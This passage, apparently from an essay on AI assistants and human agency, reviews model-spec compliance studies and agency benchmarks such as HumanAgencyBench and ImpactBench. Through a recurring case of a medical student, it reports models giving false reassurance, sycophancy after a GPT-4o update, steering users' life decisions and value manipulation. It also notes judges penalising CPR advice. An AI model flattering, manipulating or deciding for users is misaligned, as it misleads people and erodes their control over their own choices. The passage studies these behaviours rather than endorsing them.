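Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's rules from 2023, OpenAI's from 2025 and those Google published in 2022 for a system called Sparrow.

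OpenAI's document covers political manipulation and the presentation of varied political opinions, and OpenAI says it "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom". The document says that refusals should "never be preachy". It also calls for models to be rationally optimistic. In one test of that rule, which resembles the medical student's case, a student who has failed an exam asks for encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement. Such false reassurance could keep the medical student on her current path by hiding a reason to reconsider it.

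Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for every rule and kept 20 for each. Each company's models then answered the prompts and judged whether the answers complied with that company's rules. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

The judges sometimes followed a rule's wording over its purpose. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for generic advice. The scores also describe models from 2025 and earlier, and OpenAI often revises its document. The tests applied each rule to single answers, so a model could comply every time and still help narrow someone's life over two years.

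Written rules do not guarantee the behaviour they describe. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different kinds of feedback.

### Measuring support for human agency

Benchmarks can test whether models behave in ways that leave decisions with people. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her own actions. It tests six behaviours that should support agency. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another model, o3, scored the replies. The table gives averages over the models tested.

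| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but omits crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a detailed message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
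| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault. In the learning tests, for example, a reply loses 7 points for giving away the answer and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions, so a reply with both faults scores 0.

The test of important decisions most resembles the case of the medical student asking whether she should withdraw. Models typically gave hesitant answers that still recommended a choice. Scores varied widely even among OpenAI's models, from 3.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 48.8 per cent for o3. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent.

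Newer models in the study sometimes scored higher than older ones and sometimes lower. Several of the latest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while many older ones scored under 10. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7. An assistant can therefore lose a protective behaviour when its developer updates the model.

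People disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with their average score was 0.58, while a typical individual's agreement with the other people was 0.32. The model matched the average opinion better than most individuals did, but people disagreed a lot around that average. Someone who has thought for a year about leaving medicine and wants a direct recommendation might reasonably resent an assistant that withholds one, even if withholding it earns a good score.

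Each test also consists of a single message, and the tests about values use odd preferences, such as a love of palindromes, to avoid triggering safety filters. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as targets.

A newer benchmark uses longer conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6, in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. Some tests check for a helpful behaviour and others for the absence of a harmful one. In the category "Agency & Purpose", models showed the helpful behaviour in 56.0 per cent of conversations and avoided the harmful one in 43.9 per cent. In one conversation, a user was considering two jobs and the model began by recommending one. Models supported independent reasoning less often when the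 simulated user was a teenager.

Experts reviewed a sample of conversations, and their majority view matched the automated judge's 83.3 per cent of the time. But they rated the simulated users' pressure on the models to fail as significant or extreme in 61 of 86 sampled conversations, so the scores do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the model that played the users, Claude Sonnet 5, were both among the ten models tested.

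Six turns are still few compared with more than two years of advice. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes evaluating assistants over individual interactions, whole decisions and long periods. Over the long term, warning signs would include a person attempting fewer things alone or repeatedly handing over decisions she could reasonably make. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) suggests recording, for every decision that involves someone's values, whether she freely requested or endorsed the guidance, whether her own goals directed it, and whether she evaluated it before acting.

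Such records would show more about the medical student than the quality of any one reply would. They could still fail to show lock-in, because she might request, direct and carefully check two years of advice that all served an aim she could no longer question.

### The objection that prompting reflection is steering

When an assistant asks the student whether she still wants to go into medicine, it puts the question in her mind and may change her answer. A critic could say that an assistant designed to encourage reflection simply steers people towards its developer's ideal of a reflective life.

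The critic is right that these prompts are a form of influence. In Yang's experiment, people whose assistant asked permission before giving advice felt more strongly that it was trying to change their minds than people who received their letter at once. More of them also wanted to suspend the investment (57.4 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent), although a difference this large could be chance in groups of about 60.

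But the student's assistant still influences her if it says nothing, because it plans every week around medicine, and she is less likely to notice this than a direct question. The assistant can therefore only choose how it influences her, and some kinds of influence leave her more able to object. She can ignore a question, ask why the assistant raised it or tell it to stop, but it is harder for her to object when her plans leave out an option.

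In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish guidance that people authorise from goals that others set for them. They argue that AI should actively help people flourish, but recognise that this can become paternalism if a system hides its assumptions about the good life and steers everyone towards them. They think some people may choose an assistant that just follows instructions, while others may choose one that helps them live up to their longer-term aims.

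Consent answers much of the objection, but the student's case shows a limit, because she authorised her assistant to keep her on course before she knew what medical training was like. Kanwal and Tran also propose checking whether a person would later endorse the whole path that led to her present outlook. An assistant could pass this check by changing what she endorses, which is the same weakness as in scoring Bob's conversion by his final outlook. For that reason among others, they combine the check with limits on influence.

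A developer could also test whether prompts favour one answer. Suppose half of a large group of undecided students receive an invitation, meant to be neutral, to reconsider their course, and the other half receive none. If the invitation helps people think, some should become more committed and others less. If nearly all the invited students move towards leaving, the wording may be pushing them, or the invitation may have revealed doubts that many already had. Testing different wordings would help show which explanation is right.

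### Why companies may prefer agreement

Even if these measures work, companies may lose users by adopting them. Earlier experiments found that people tend to trust an agreeable AI more and are more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues argue that systems trained for short-term satisfaction may learn behaviour that weakens people's control over their lives in the long term. For example, a student who wants reassurance might give a thumbs-down to the reply that would have helped her most.

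However, users do not always want agreement. Kim and colleagues asked 20 people what help they wanted from AI with challenges in their lives, allowing more than one answer. Objective advice and strategies were chosen by 11, insightful questions by 10, and soothing words by 5. People's survey answers may differ from what they reward in the moment, but these answers suggest that some would knowingly choose a less agreeable assistant if they could identify one.

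Sharma and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks could help people make that choice. They also propose training models on users' long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with people periodically. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues present their results as labels, modelled on food labels, so that people can compare assistants. Labels would help only if users looked at them and companies did not train models just to do well on the tests.

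The measures also differ in how much they are likely to reduce users' approval. Users may hardly notice if an assistant gives less weight to their old preferences or reports the same facts whatever their opinions. Uninvited counter-arguments and questions before a task are much more noticeable, and Yang's results suggest that they interrupt what people set out to do. A company that cares mainly about ratings would probably adopt the less noticeable measures first. Those would improve the student's plans, but the assistant might not ask her about the leave before Friday.
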